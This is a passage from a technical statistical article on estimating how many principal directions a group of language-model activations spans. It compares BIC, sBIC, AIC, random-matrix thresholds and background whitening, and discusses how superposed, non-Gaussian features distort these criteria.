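be the approximate marginal likelihood of the k-direction model if the true dimension were j. The sBIC score is ln Lₖ, where Lₖ is a weighted average of these approximations:

Lₖ = [A(k, 0)L₀ + … + A(k, k)Lₖ] / [L₀ + … + Lₖ].

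A smaller model's weight is its own score, so a dimension that explains the data well counts for more. The calculation starts with L₀ = A(0, 0), which is the ordinary BIC value. At each later step the smaller models' scores are already known, and Lₖ is the only positive solution of the quadratic equation

Lₖ² + [L₀ + … + Lₖ₋₁ − A(k, k)] Lₖ − [A(k, 0)L₀ + … + A(k, k − 1)Lₖ₋₁] = 0.

sBIC needs only the log-likelihoods ℓₖ from the data, so it uses the same eigendecomposition as BIC and takes hardly any extra time. Drton and Plummer derived the equation heuristically, by replacing unknown marginal likelihoods with approximations. They then proved that sBIC is consistent and stays within a bounded distance of the true log marginal likelihood.

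Take again the ten eigenvalues 5, 2, 1.3 and seven of 0.95, with n = 200. The first direction is so strong that sBIC and BIC both score it at 124.4 relative to no directions. For two directions, the approximate log marginal likelihood is 138.5 if only one direction is real and 126.5 if both are. BIC always uses the lower figure, while sBIC arrives at 131.4. For three directions sBIC gives 124.2, so it selects k = 2, as BIC and Minka's formula do. The odds are quite different, though:

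| Criterion | Odds of two directions over one | Odds of two directions over three | Activations needed to select the third |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIC | 9 to 1 | 15 million to 1 | about 1,220 |
| sBIC | 1,150 to 1 | 1,400 to 1 | about 580 |
| Minka's formula | 16,000 to 1 | 100 to 1 | about 580 |

sBIC's smaller penalty also makes it add false directions more often than BIC does. In two-dimensional noise, it adds one with probability about ½(1/√n + 1/n), which is 5.5% for 100 activations and 0.5% for 10,000. The corresponding probabilities for BIC are 1% and 0.01%.

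### Simulations with a known number of directions

Drton and Plummer first tested sBIC on reduced-rank regression, where the task is to find the rank of a matrix that maps one set of variables to another. They used 15 inputs, 10 outputs and a true rank of 5, with 200 simulated datasets at each sample size. At n = 300, BIC chose rank 3 or 4 in virtually every dataset, while sBIC chose the correct rank in the vast majority. At n = 1,000, each criterion chose the wrong rank in two of the 200 datasets.

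The gap can be as large for PPCA. Drton and colleagues generated 2,000 Gaussian datasets with p = 20 and n = 500, in which nine directions had variance 2 and the other eleven had variance 1. sBIC selected nine directions in 75.6% of the datasets and BIC in 0.3%.

BIC fails almost completely here, even though a direction with twice the noise variance isn't particularly weak at this sample size. The model with no directions fits fairly well with its noise variance set to 1.45, the average of all twenty variances. Using the true variances, including the nine directions raises the log-likelihood by about 298. Fitting their 144 extra parameters to the sample adds about half a unit per parameter, or 72, for a total gain of about 370. BIC's penalty for the nine directions is 447, so the score is better for the model with none.

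This can happen even when the signal is strong, if most directions carry it. In another set of runs with p = 20 and n = 250, seventeen directions had variance 5 and three had variance 1. BIC selected zero directions in every run, for an average error of 17.00. sBIC did little better, with an average error of 16.85. With 4,000 observations, both found all seventeen in nearly every run.

Those runs belong to a larger comparison with 1,000 datasets per setting. It included generalised cross-validation (GCV), which chooses k by estimating the error in predicting omitted entries of the data matrix. It also included two versions of Bouveyron and colleagues' closed-form marginal likelihood, called the normal-gamma method after its priors. The table gives the percentage of correct choices when p = 20 and five directions have variances of 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6 above a noise floor of 1.

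| Criterion | n = 30 | n = 50 | n = 250 | n = 4,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| sBIC | 10 | 14 | 98 | 100 |
| BIC | 0 | 0 | 39 | 100 |
| Normal-gamma, prior set from the true covariance and rank | 46 | 56 | 75 | 100 |
| Normal-gamma, prior set for 19 directions | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GCV | 14 | 27 | 31 | 8 |

sBIC is clearly the best choice at n = 250. At n = 30 it is usually wrong, although its average error of 1.5 directions is much smaller than BIC's 3.9. On pure noise at that sample size the order reverses, with BIC correctly selecting zero directions in every run and sBIC in about 80%. GCV gets worse between 250 and 4,000 observations, and its errors at 4,000 are nearly all by a single direction. It does much better when the signal directions have equal variance. With five directions of variance 5, it is right in every run from n = 250 upwards.

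### The normal-gamma method and its prior

The normal-gamma formula averages over the prior separately for each observation. Drton and colleagues show that, as the sample grows, it selects the k for which the distribution of a single observation, averaged over the prior, is closest to the true distribution. More data therefore doesn't reduce the influence of the prior, and the selected k isn't guaranteed to be r.

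Even setting the prior from the true covariance and rank doesn't ensure that the method chooses the correct dimension. With p = 20 and a single direction of variance 5, the version with this prior chose correctly in 16% of runs at n = 30 and in none at n = 4,000, while BIC's accuracy rose from 67% to 100%.

Bouveyron and colleagues found their method much more reliable than the others they tested in simulations with 50 dimensions, 40 to 100 observations and 20 signal directions of equal strength. In one dataset with 40 observations, their method selected 19 directions, while Minka's approximation assigned a probability of 74% to 18 directions and 26% to 19. Over 50 repetitions of each setting, their method was the only one to give satisfactory results with both strong and weak signals.

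Bouveyron and colleagues centre the prior for the noise on the fitted noise floor, separately for each k. They choose the remaining setting from the shape of the marginal-likelihood curve, and discard settings where the curve rises more gently before its peak than it falls afterwards, because they consider underestimating the dimension worse than overestimating it. The eigenvalues therefore influence the answer through the prior, although the formula itself does not use them. Drton and colleagues tested the formula without this tuning, so their results show that it is sensitive to the prior, but they don't measure how well the complete procedure works. The tuned method may be useful for small groups, but it doesn't have the guarantee that BIC and sBIC have for large ones.

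### Real data and clustered data

Drton and colleagues also applied BIC and sBIC to two small real datasets, using each criterion to choose both the model (PPCA or factor analysis) and the number of directions. On the scores of 24 athletes in the ten events of the 2008 Olympic decathlon, BIC selected PPCA with one direction and sBIC selected factor analysis with four factors. On 14 taste ratings of 21 wines, both criteria selected PPCA, with four directions under BIC and eight under sBIC.

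Nobody knows the true dimension of either dataset. Drton and colleagues consider one direction too few for the decathlon because several of the later eigenvalues still account for a good share of the variance, but this is the kind of judgement by eye that a criterion is supposed to replace. Both datasets have at most about twice as many observations as variables, so large-sample theory offers little help in choosing between the answers.

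Researchers who cluster activations have to choose the number of clusters as well as the number of directions in each. Lu, Malott and colleagues (2026), in *Mixtures of spatial factor analyzers for tensor-variate data*, tested whether BIC can choose both at once. They generated 100 datasets of 1,000 observations from four clusters, each with four factors, and fitted models with every combination of three to five clusters and three to five factors. BIC chose four clusters in all 100 datasets, with four factors in 95 of them and five factors in the rest.

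This result is encouraging for BIC, but the test was fairly easy. The clusters differed in their means as well as their covariances, and BIC's estimate of the number of factors could be off by at most one. Each observation was a table of 100 locations by ten variables, and the factors described only the ten variables, so each observation provided 100 rows of evidence about a ten-dimensional covariance. A language-model activation, by contrast, is a single vector with hundreds or thousands of coordinates.

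BIC's penalty is also too large for surplus clusters. Drton and Plummer give a learning coefficient of 3/4 for a mixture of two one-dimensional Gaussians with known variance fitted to data from a single Gaussian, which is half the 3/2 used in BIC. Using BIC to choose both the number of clusters and the dimension can therefore merge real clusters and miss real directions when the sample is small.

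## Theory when activations are wide and samples are few

The consistency results for BIC and sBIC assume fixed p, but an activation from Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 coordinates, and a researcher may have only a few hundred examples of a concept. The ratio c = p/n (unrelated to the learning coefficient c(k, r)) is then far from zero, and large-sample theory is unreliable. Random matrix theory covers this case by letting p and n grow together with c fixed. It shows that a direction must reach a certain strength to noticeably affect the eigenvalues, and that BIC misses many directions that reach that strength.

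### How noise spreads the eigenvalues

Suppose a group of activations is pure noise, with variance σ² in every direction. The true eigenvalues all equal σ², but the sample eigenvalues don't. When p and n are both large, they fill the interval between two edges,

a = σ²(1 − √c)² and b = σ²(1 + √c)².

The Marchenko-Pastur law gives their density inside the interval. For c ≤ 1 it is

f(x) = √((b − x)(x − a)) / (2πcσ²x).

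With p = 4,096 and n = 8,192, the ratio c = p/n is 0.5 and the edges of the eigenvalue distribution are 0.086σ² and 2.91σ². The largest sample eigenvalue is about 34 times the smallest, although every direction has the same true variance. PCA finds the direction in which these particular activations vary most, and with 4,096 dimensions and only two samples per dimension, chance alone makes the sample variance in some direction much larger than σ².

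The PPCA log-likelihood depends on how nearly equal the discarded eigenvalues are, so their spread looks like signal. A useful penalty must be large enough to offset its effect on the likelihood.

### The weakest direction that shows

Now add one real direction to the noise. Its spike-to-noise ratio s is the excess of the spike over the noise floor, divided by the floor:

s = (true eigenvalue − σ²) / σ².

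A direction with s = 1 has twice the variance of a noise direction. Baik, Ben Arous and Péché found that the sample eigenvalue behaves in two quite different ways depending on s. If s is greater than √c, the largest sample eigenvalue separates from the noise and settles near

σ²(1 + s)(1 + c/s),

which lies above the upper edge b. If s is at most √c, the largest sample eigenvalue stays at the edge. Chakraborty, Mukherjee and Chakrabarti (2020), in *High dimensional PCA*, explain that it then has the same limiting distribution as under pure noise, called the Tracy-Widom distribution. The largest eigenvalue therefore can't reveal a direction below the transition.

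At c = 0.5 the transition is at s = 0.71. A direction with s = 1 has a true eigenvalue of 2σ² and a sample eigenvalue near 3σ², only slightly above the edge at 2.91σ². With 200 activations in 4,096 dimensions, c is about 20 and the transition rises to 4.5, so a direction needs a variance of at least 5.5σ² for its sample eigenvalue to rise above the edge.

A visible eigenvalue also doesn't guarantee an accurate direction. Above the transition, the squared cosine of the angle between the estimated and the true direction tends to

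(1 − c/s²) / (1 + c/s).

For s = 1 and c = 0.5, this is 1/3. PCA would correctly detect an extra direction, but two thirds of the estimated direction's squared length would be noise. Erasing the direction or steering along it therefore requires a stronger signal than counting it does.

### What BIC and sBIC require

Bai, Choi and Fujikoshi (2018), in *Consistency of AIC and BIC in Estimating the Number of Significant Components*, proved that BIC needs spikes that grow with the sample when c is fixed. If the weakest spike grows more slowly than log n, BIC is inconsistent, and if all the spikes grow faster than log n, it is consistent. Drton and colleagues found the exact boundary for c between 0 and 1 and a fixed number of directions. To leading order, the weakest spike must satisfy

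s > c log n for BIC and s > (c/2) log n for sBIC.

Above its threshold, each criterion selects the true dimension with probability tending to 1. Below it, that probability tends to 0.

The BIC threshold follows from the earlier condition for adding a direction, which sets the gain in log-likelihood against the penalty. If ρ is again the ratio of the sample eigenvalue to the noise floor, and k is small compared with p, BIC includes the direction when

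ρ − 1 − ln ρ > c ln n.

The eigenvalue formula gives ρ = (1 + s)(1 + c/s) = 1 + s + c + c/s. When c ln n is large, s must also be large to meet the BIC condition. Then ρ − 1 is close to s and ln ρ is comparatively small, so the condition reduces to approximately s > c ln n. The sBIC penalty for adding a direction is half as large, which halves the threshold.

For p = 4,096 and n = 8,192, ln n is 9.01, so the leading-order thresholds are about 4.5 for BIC and 2.25 for sBIC, compared with 0.71 for the transition. Solving the full condition gives higher thresholds, about 5.9 for BIC and 3.2 for sBIC, mainly because ln ρ is still around 2 at the BIC threshold.

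BIC can reject a direction that is clearly visible in the spectrum. A direction with s = 2 has a sample eigenvalue near 3.75σ², while the noise eigenvalues end at 2.91σ², and chance moves the largest of them by less than 0.01σ². Including the direction raises the log-likelihood by about 5,850, but the added penalty is 18,450 under BIC and 9,230 under sBIC, so both criteria reject it.

More activations lower every threshold. The table solves the full condition for p = 4,096, and includes AIC for comparison.

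| Activations n | c | Transition | AIC | sBIC | BIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,192 | 0.5 | 0.71 | 1.24 | 3.17 | 5.94 |
| 40,960 | 0.1 | 0.32 | 0.45 | 1.23 | 2.09 |
| 409,600 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.37 | 0.57 |

Even with a hundred activations per dimension, BIC detects a spike only if it is nearly six times as strong as the weakest visible one. The leading-order formula becomes unreliable here because c ln n is no longer large. In the last row, it gives a BIC threshold of 0.13, less than a quarter of the full solution.

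### Why AIC does better here

AIC's penalty is 1 per parameter, so its condition is ρ − 1 − ln ρ > 2c, neither side of which grows with n. Bai and colleagues call this the gap condition and proved that AIC is consistent when the weakest spike satisfies it. When c = 0.5, the condition requires s > 1.24.

This reverses the large-sample result, in which BIC is consistent and AIC keeps adding false directions. *Estimation of the number of principal components in high-dimensional multivariate extremes* (2025) reports the same reversal for the principal components of extreme events. AIC behaves differently here because random variation in the log-likelihood gain from a false direction is small compared with the gap between the gain and the penalty. In two dimensions, the gain and the AIC penalty are both a few units, so either can be larger by chance. With p = 4,096 and n = 8,192, adding the direction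 with the largest noise eigenvalue raises the log-likelihood by about 3,460, while the AIC penalty is 4,096. The gain varies by only about 20, so AIC almost never adds the direction.

AIC still misses spikes between 0.71 and 1.24. In simulations, *Detection of the number of principal components by extended AIC-type method* (2017) found that AIC tends to choose too few directions when the signal is weak and p/n is fixed. Lowering the charge per parameter closes the gap. The lowest workable charge makes the penalty equal to the gain from the largest noise eigenvalue:

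½ + 1/√c − ln(1 + √c)/c,

which is 0.845 at c = 0.5 and approaches AIC's value of 1 as c shrinks. A charge exactly at this value would leave no protection against chance, so Chakraborty and colleagues add a margin. They choose the smallest margin that gives almost no errors on 500 simulated sets of pure noise. For p = 500 and n = 1,000, this puts the threshold 0.20 above the transition, at 0.91.

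These results require the activations to have a finite fourth moment, but not to be Gaussian. When Bai and colleagues simulated data from a Student t distribution with four degrees of freedom, which has no finite fourth moment, AIC was inconsistent and mostly erred by overestimating the dimension. AIC also depends heavily on a flat noise floor, as the generalised criteria below show.

### Fewer activations than dimensions

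When n is below p, the sample covariance is singular, with at most n − 1 nonzero eigenvalues. The fit can then become infinite, as with the seven weekday averages. For 512 activations in 4,096 dimensions, c = 8 and the transition is at s = 2.83. In pure noise, 511 sample eigenvalues lie between 3.3σ² and 14.7σ², and the rest are zero.

Bai and colleagues propose replacements called quasi-AIC and quasi-BIC. These use the fact that the p × p covariance matrix has the same nonzero eigenvalues as an n × n matrix of inner products between activations. The quasi-criteria average only the nonzero eigenvalues and exchange the roles of sample size and dimension, putting n − 1 in place of p and p in place of n. With ρ′ = (1 + s)(1 + c/s)/c, quasi-AIC includes a direction if

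ρ′ − 1 − ln ρ′ > 2/c,

and quasi-BIC replaces 2/c by (ln p)/c. In the example, quasi-AIC needs s above about 4.1 and quasi-BIC about 16.

Bai and colleagues justify these criteria by the behaviour of the eigenvalues, because the usual derivations of AIC and BIC fail when the determinants are zero. They also have to assume that the directions the sample doesn't span have the same variance as the noise. In their simulations with p = 3n and four real directions, both criteria missed directions when the weakest had s = 2.33, even though this was above the transition at 1.73. When the weakest had s = 7, quasi-AIC was consistent, but quasi-BIC still chose too few directions.

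A common alternative is to project the activations into a smaller space first and then apply ordinary BIC. The risks depend on how the smaller space is chosen:

- Projecting onto the leading principal components of the same activations keeps the largest noise eigenvalues and throws away the rest. In the example above, the 50 largest noise eigenvalues lie between about 12σ² and 14.7σ². PPCA would then estimate a noise floor near 13σ², and real directions would hardly stand out from it.
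- Projecting onto m random directions leaves the noise variance alone but keeps only about m/p of each real direction's signal. Going from 4,096 dimensions to 256 divides s by 16, while the transition falls only from 2.83 to 0.71. A direction now needs an original s of about 11.3 to be visible, four times as much as before.
- Projecting onto the principal components of a large, separate set of activations avoids reusing the data. But it removes any part of the concept that varies little in that other set, and no later test on the projected activations can recover it.

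The third option is the most defensible if the researcher reports the result as the dimension within the chosen subspace. Bouveyron and colleagues avoid projection because their closed-form marginal likelihood exists for any n, but the dimension they select depends on the prior.

### Thresholds from random matrix theory

Another approach compares the eigenvalues directly with those that noise alone would produce. The simplest version counts the eigenvalues above the Marchenko-Pastur edge. Since the largest noise eigenvalue sometimes falls slightly above this edge, more careful methods use the Tracy-Widom distribution to set a margin.

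*On the number of principal components in high dimensions* (2017) compares its own estimators with two methods of this kind. Kritchman and Nadler's method tests the eigenvalues from the largest down and stops at the first one that noise could plausibly explain. It assumes Gaussian noise with equal variance in every direction, and it controls the probability of mistaking noise for a signal. Passemier and Yao's method uses the differences between consecutive eigenvalues and stops when they become small. As Chakraborty and colleagues explain, differences between noise eigenvalues shrink faster than those between spikes, even when the spikes have equal strength. This makes the method consistent down to the transition.

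*Confidence Intervals for the Number of Components in Factor Analysis* (2022) also tests the eigenvalues in order, but it first scales every coordinate to unit variance. This scaling makes sense for measurements in different units, but for activations it makes the estimated number of components depend on the choice of axes, which PPCA avoids.

A sequence of tests can also show how uncertain the estimated dimension is. *The Tracy–Widom limit for the largest eigenvalues of singular complex Wishart matrices* (2008) builds a 95% confidence set for the number of factors in stock returns, consisting of every number below seven that a 5% test fails to reject in favour of a larger one. A researcher with few activations could likewise report a range of dimensions instead of a single number.

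*The Optimal Hard Threshold for Singular Values is 4/sqrt(3)* (Gavish and Donoho, 2013) instead derives a threshold for reconstructing a low-rank signal from a noisy matrix with the smallest squared error. Keeping a component reduces this error only if its estimated direction is accurate enough, so the threshold is well above the noise edge. At c = 0.5, it removes singular values below 1.9786√n σ, which corresponds to a sample eigenvalue of 3.91σ² and a spike-to-noise ratio of about 2.19.

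Their threshold is therefore designed to drop some real directions. Gavish and Donoho proved that, in the large-matrix limit, its reconstruction error is never higher than that of keeping exactly the true number of components. For square matrices, keeping the true number has a worst-case error 5/3 times as large. An estimate of r based on this threshold would be too low whenever some directions lie between 0.71 and 2.19. The theory assumes a fixed rank and independent noise of equal variance. If the noise variance is unknown, the method estimates it from the median singular value.

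The noise in activations is unlikely to be equal in every direction. Hung, Huang and Ing (2020), in *A generalized information criterion for high-dimensional PCA rank selection*, allow the true noise eigenvalues to differ, while still fitting the ordinary PPCA model. Like AIC, their criterion (GIC) estimates how much the fit overstates performance on new data. For each pair of a kept direction j and a discarded direction l, AIC charges 1 and GIC charges

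λₗ(λⱼ − v) / (v(λⱼ − λₗ)),

where v is the fitted noise floor. This equals 1 if λₗ = v, and it grows when a kept eigenvalue is close to a discarded one. Uneven noise therefore raises the penalty, and directions that are hard to separate from noise cost the most.

Hung and colleagues tested the criteria on Gaussian data with five real directions, 500 observations and c of 0.5, 1 or 1.5. When the noise variance was the same in every direction, AIC did slightly better than GIC. When they drew the noise variances evenly from 0.2 to 1.8, AIC chose too many directions at c = 0.5 and c = 1. When the noise variances took only the values 0.2, 1 and 1.8, AIC chose far too many at every c. GIC reliably selected five directions in all these settings, but BIC did so only when the spikes were strong enough to pass its much higher threshold. BIC's heavy penalty is therefore of some use, because it protects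 against the uneven noise that makes AIC choose too many directions.

The next table compares the methods at p = 4,096 and n = 8,192 with a flat noise floor. The last column gives the squared cosine between the estimated and true directions for a spike exactly at the threshold.

| Method | Smallest s detected | Squared cosine |
|---|---|---|
| Tracy-Widom tests (in the limit) | 0.71 | 0 |
| AIC | 1.24 | 0.48 |
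| GIC | 1.94 | 0.69 |
| Gavish and Donoho | 2.19 | 0.73 |
| sBIC | 3.17 | 0.82 |
| BIC | 5.94 | 0.91 |

BIC selects too few directions at this ratio of dimensions to samples, but the ones it selects are estimated accurately. A Tracy-Widom test finds many more, and the weakest of these may be nearly orthogonal to the true directions. A stricter threshold such as BIC's may therefore be the better choice for an intervention on the model, even though it misses some real directions.

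### When many directions carry signal

Most of this theory keeps r fixed while p and n grow, but a broad group of activations may vary in dozens or hundreds of directions. *Limiting Laws for Divergent Spiked Eigenvalues and Largest Non-spiked Eigenvalue* (2017) allows r to grow if it stays much smaller than n^(1/6) and the spiked eigenvalues grow without limit. This condition on growth rates gives no cutoff for a particular sample, but n^(1/6) is only about 4.5 for 8,192 activations.

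Forner, Maloney and Rosenow (2025), in *BBP Phase Transition for an Extensive Number of Outliers*, studied the case in which r is a fixed fraction of p and every real direction has the same strength. The real directions then produce a continuous band of eigenvalues in place of separate outliers, and they also change the shape of the noise band. The two bands separate only if the signal is strong enough. For small r/p, the threshold is approximately

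s = √c + (3/2) √c (1 + √c)^(2/3) (r/p)^(1/3).

Because of the cube root, the threshold rises quickly as directions are added. At c = 0.5 and p = 4,096, it is 0.71 for one direction, about 0.91 for ten and 1.15 for a hundred. Forner and colleagues derived the formula with the replica method, a technique from statistical physics that relies on an unproved continuation step. Their numerical calculations agree closely with the formula for small r/p.

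Below this threshold the spectrum has no gap, so a method that looks for one can't count the real directions, though the band's shape may still differ from the Marchenko-Pastur law. If the directions differ in strength, some may be visible while others remain hidden. *Tracy-Widom, Gaussian, and Bootstrap* (2025) therefore distinguishes the number of eigenvalues above the transition from the number of factors in the model. The two numbers agree only if every factor is strong enough. Hung and colleagues define the target rank as the number of spikes that separate from the noise. Under that definition the correct rank depends on n, so collecting more activations can raise it even if the network doesn't change.

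## What superposed and non-Gaussian features do to the criterion

The theory so far assumes that the noise has equal variance in every direction, and much of it also assumes Gaussian data. Activations built from superposed features meet neither assumption. Unequal noise variance is the more lasting problem, because it makes BIC select a higher dimension as the number of activations grows, until it selects p − 1. Non-Gaussian data mainly makes the estimates less reliable at a given sample size. Even a correct k gives only the number of dimensions that the variation spans.

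### Different features with the same covariance

PPCA's likelihood depends on the activations only through their mean and covariance, so quite different arrangements of features in a plane can give the same answer:

- Three independent sparse features point in directions 120 degrees apart, and each has a coefficient of variance v.
- Two independent features have perpendicular directions, and each has a coefficient of variance 3v/2.
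- One feature places activations evenly around a circle of radius √(3v).

For the three directions, φ₁φ₁ᵀ + φ₂φ₂ᵀ + φ₃φ₃ᵀ equals 3/2 times the identity within the plane, so every direction has variance 3v/2. The circle's variance in each direction is half its squared radius, which is also 3v/2. With the same background noise and enough activations, BIC selects k = 2 in every case, although the plane holds three features for the three directions, two for the perpendicular pair and one for the circle. The perpendicular pair can be split into independent parts, unlike the circle, but this difference appears only in statistics beyond the covariance, such as those used in independent component analysis and tests of divisibility.

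The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes two sparse features stored in a single dimension. As the features become rarer, a decoder with a simple nonlinearity recovers both almost perfectly, but every linear decoder leaves at least half of each feature's variance unexplained.

The gap between the dimension of a subspace and the number of features in it can be much larger. Huang and Hahn (2025), in *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning*, trained a small network to compress 40 features into 12 dimensions and reconstruct them. The features came in two groups of 20, with at most one feature per group active at a time. The network learned to represent the groups in perpendicular subspaces of five dimensions each. The correct k for one group is therefore 5, although it contains 20 features.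 Huang and Hahn suggest treating such a group as one multi-dimensional feature because its members are never active together, which would make the count one.

The number of features has no useful upper limit either. In *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) proved that the number of features a layer can store and a linear readout can recover can grow exponentially with the layer's width, if few features are active at once. Their construction uses random directions, which are nearly perpendicular in a wide layer.

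### The covariance of many superposed features

Suppose an activation is the sum α₁φ₁ + … + α_Mφ_M, with M unit directions. If the coefficients are uncorrelated and coefficient i has variance vᵢ, the covariance is

C = v₁φ₁φ₁ᵀ + … + v_Mφ_Mφ_Mᵀ.

Sparsity affects C only through the variances vᵢ. If feature i fires with probability q, and its coefficient when it fires is Gaussian with mean 0 and variance τ², then vᵢ = qτ². A rare strong feature can therefore contribute as much to C as a common weak one.

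If every feature has the same variance v and an independent random direction, C has the same form as the sample covariance of pure noise, with M features in place of n activations. Its eigenvalues therefore follow the Marchenko-Pastur law with p/M in place of p/n. They average Mv/p and range from (1 − √(p/M))² to (1 + √(p/M))² times that average. For p = 1,000 and M = 10,000, they range from 0.47 to 1.73 times the average. These are eigenvalues of the true covariance, so they would differ even with unlimited data, whereas PPCA assigns a single variance to the whole floor.

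| Features per dimension (M/p) | Eigenvalues relative to their average | Variance one feature needs to stand out, relative to each of the others |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.09 to 2.91 | 2.4 |
| 10 | 0.47 to 1.73 | 4.2 |
| 100 | 0.81 to 1.21 | 11 |
| 1,000 | 0.94 to 1.06 | 33 |

The last column is 1 + √(M/p), the strength above which one extra feature produces an eigenvalue larger than all the rest. A weaker feature would not show up as a separate eigenvalue, however many activations were collected. Adding more features makes the floor flatter but also raises it, so a single feature has to be stronger to show.

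Evenly spaced directions would remove the unevenness, as in the 120-degree example, where the floor is exactly flat. *Spectral Superposition* (2026) distinguishes features that lie within a single eigenvalue of the feature geometry from features spread across many. When features are spread across many, an eigenvector that PPCA selects need not match any one feature.

Evenly spaced features produce a flat eigenvalue floor only if they also have equal variances, which is unlikely in language. *On the Spectral Flattening of Quantized Embeddings* (Huang, Fang and colleagues, 2026) models the covariance of token embeddings as a sum of outer products weighted by token frequency. The frequency of the j-th most common token falls roughly as j^(−α), and the embeddings are nearly perpendicular, so the eigenvalues follow the same power law.

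Huang and colleagues also argue that the tail of this spectrum behaves like white noise in very wide layers, which would justify PPCA's assumption of a flat noise floor. But they compare the tail with white noise on an absolute scale, where both shrink to zero as the layer widens. PPCA's fit depends on the ratios between eigenvalues, which don't approach 1. With p = 4,096 and α = 1.1, the eigenvalues after the first hundred range from 0.22 to 12.8 times their average.

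Correlations between features add to the unevenness. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) explains that interference behaves like unstructured noise when features are sparse and weakly correlated. But in text data, a few principal components often capture most of the covariance between features.

Studies of language models have used both descriptions of the spectrum. *Spectral Scaling Laws in Language Models* (2025) models the eigenvalues of feed-forward activations by a power law, and *Spectral Lens* (2026) fits separate power laws to ranges of large and small eigenvalues. *EigenTrack* (2025) uses the Marchenko-Pastur law as a noise baseline, on the grounds that layer normalisation and training leave activations only weakly correlated across dimensions. But layer normalisation fixes the mean and scale of each activation's coordinates, which doesn't prevent two coordinates from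 varying together across activations. EigenTrack uses the distance from the baseline to detect hallucinations, and a detector can work well even if its baseline is inaccurate.

### Why the selected dimension rises with the sample

Let γ₁ ≥ … ≥ γ_p be the true eigenvalues, and let mₖ be the average of those after the k-th. With p fixed and n large, adding the k-th direction raises the log-likelihood by about n·gₖ, where

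gₖ = ½ [ (p − k + 1) ln mₖ₋₁ − (p − k) ln mₖ − ln γₖ ].

Here mₖ₋₁ is the average of γₖ and p − k copies of mₖ, and gₖ measures how far the geometric mean of these numbers falls below mₖ₋₁. So gₖ is positive unless γₖ = mₖ. Since γₖ is at least as large as every later eigenvalue, it can equal their average, mₖ, only if they all equal γₖ. Each direction taken from a tail of unequal eigenvalues therefore raises the log-likelihood by a fixed amount per activation.

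The BIC penalty for that direction grows only as ln n, so BIC eventually includes it. If the two smallest eigenvalues differ, BIC keeps adding directions as n grows, until k = p − 1.

BIC is still consistent here. Only the PPCA model with p − 1 directions contains a covariance matrix whose two smallest eigenvalues differ. BIC therefore selects the true PPCA model, but this no longer helps find a feature subspace. The same happens with sBIC, whose penalty also grows as ln n.

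The next table gives the number of activations at which each criterion adds one direction above an otherwise flat floor, for p = 4,096. The numbers come from solving the same condition as before, which allows for the upward bias of sample eigenvalues.

| Variance relative to the floor | AIC | sBIC | BIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 11,000 | about 60,000 | about 145,000 |
| 1.1 | about 580,000 | about 5.9 million | about 13.5 million |

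BIC would count even a direction 10% above the floor in a sample of 13.5 million token activations, which is feasible to record.

In the example with 10,000 equal features in 1,000 dimensions, BIC selects a first direction at about 47,000 activations, even though no feature stands out. By about 102,000 activations, an unrestricted covariance matrix has a better BIC than a model with no directions. This is because the eigenvalues have an average logarithm of −0.052 when their average is 1, so the unrestricted model gains half of 0.052 in log-likelihood per dimension and activation. At about a hundred activations per dimension, that gain is enough to outweigh the penalty for its half a million extra parameters.

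Limiting n can keep BIC from adding background directions. Suppose the same background also contains a circular feature whose two directions each have five times the floor's variance. BIC adds both directions at around 3,000 activations and adds no background directions until about 47,000, so k stays at 2 while n grows more than tenfold. A researcher can look for such a plateau by computing k on random subsamples of increasing size. For a feature with twice the floor's variance, the plateau runs only from roughly 30,000 to 47,000 activations and would be easy to miss.

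Where there is no plateau, choosing a cap on n amounts to choosing a variance threshold. At p = 4,096, a cap of 409,600 activations means counting directions whose variance is at least 57% above the floor. That may be a sensible convention, but no statistical principle determines the cap.

### Whitening with a background covariance

A more direct repair is to measure the uneven floor and remove it. Let B be the covariance of activations from outside the group, and replace each activation x in the group by B^(−1/2)x. If the group's covariance is B + WWᵀ, the transformed covariance is

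I + B^(−1/2)WWᵀB^(−1/2).

This is exactly the PPCA form. Multiplying W by an invertible matrix doesn't change its rank, so the number of signal directions stays the same. Multiplying the fitted directions by B^(1/2) takes them back to the original space.

The review *Contrastive Dimension Reduction* (2025) describes a model for such comparisons between a foreground and a background group. The background covariance is SSᵀ + σ²I and the foreground covariance is SSᵀ + WWᵀ + σ²I, where S describes the shared variation and W describes the variation specific to the foreground. Whitening by the background covariance turns this model into PPCA.

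*Contrastive Principal Component Analysis* (2017) subtracts α times the background covariance from the foreground covariance and takes the leading eigenvectors of the result. The user chooses how many to keep. The subtraction doesn't leave the equal trailing eigenvalues that probabilistic PCA assumes when BIC is applied to it, and it can make some eigenvalues negative. *Probabilistic Contrastive Principal Component Analysis* (2020) uses a probabilistic model for the comparison, and reduces to ordinary PCA when the weight on the background is zero.

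Whitening is common in work on sparse autoencoders. *Data Whitening Improves Sparse Autoencoder Learning* (2025) estimates a mean and covariance from the target layer and rescales every principal component to unit variance before training. For choosing k, the background sample must exclude the group, because whitening a group by its own covariance makes every eigenvalue equal to 1, and BIC then selects no directions. If the background contains the concept even occasionally, it has some variance along the concept's directions, so whitening weakens the signal.

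The background covariance also needs a lot of data. With ten background activations per dimension, the whitened floor runs from 0.58 to 2.14, even if the group has the same background covariance and an unlimited number of activations. Bringing the top of the floor within 10% of its correct value takes about 460 background activations per dimension, or 1.9 million for p = 4,096. If the group keeps growing while the background sample doesn't, BIC will again count errors in the floor as signal. Using a background sample much larger than the group is a sound precaution.

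Small eigenvalues cause trouble because whitening divides by them. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) adds 10⁻⁴ times the largest eigenvalue to every eigenvalue before whitening. This is reasonable for training an autoencoder, but it leaves the weakest directions only partly whitened. A direction whose variance equals the added amount has variance ½ after whitening instead of 1, so the variances of the weakest directions are unequal again.

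The assumption that both groups share a background is the hardest to check. Weekday tokens in a few sentence templates have less varied contexts than tokens from a general corpus, so whitening by the corpus covariance would over-correct some directions and under-correct others. The same templates with other words in place of the weekdays would provide a closer background. If the two backgrounds differ only by an overall scale factor, the PPCA dimension is unaffected.

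### Rare features and extreme activations

Kurtosis is the fourth moment of a centred variable divided by its squared variance, and equals 3 for a Gaussian. The sparse feature described above has variance qτ² and fourth moment 3qτ⁴, so its kurtosis is 3/q, or 300 for a feature that fires on 1% of tokens.

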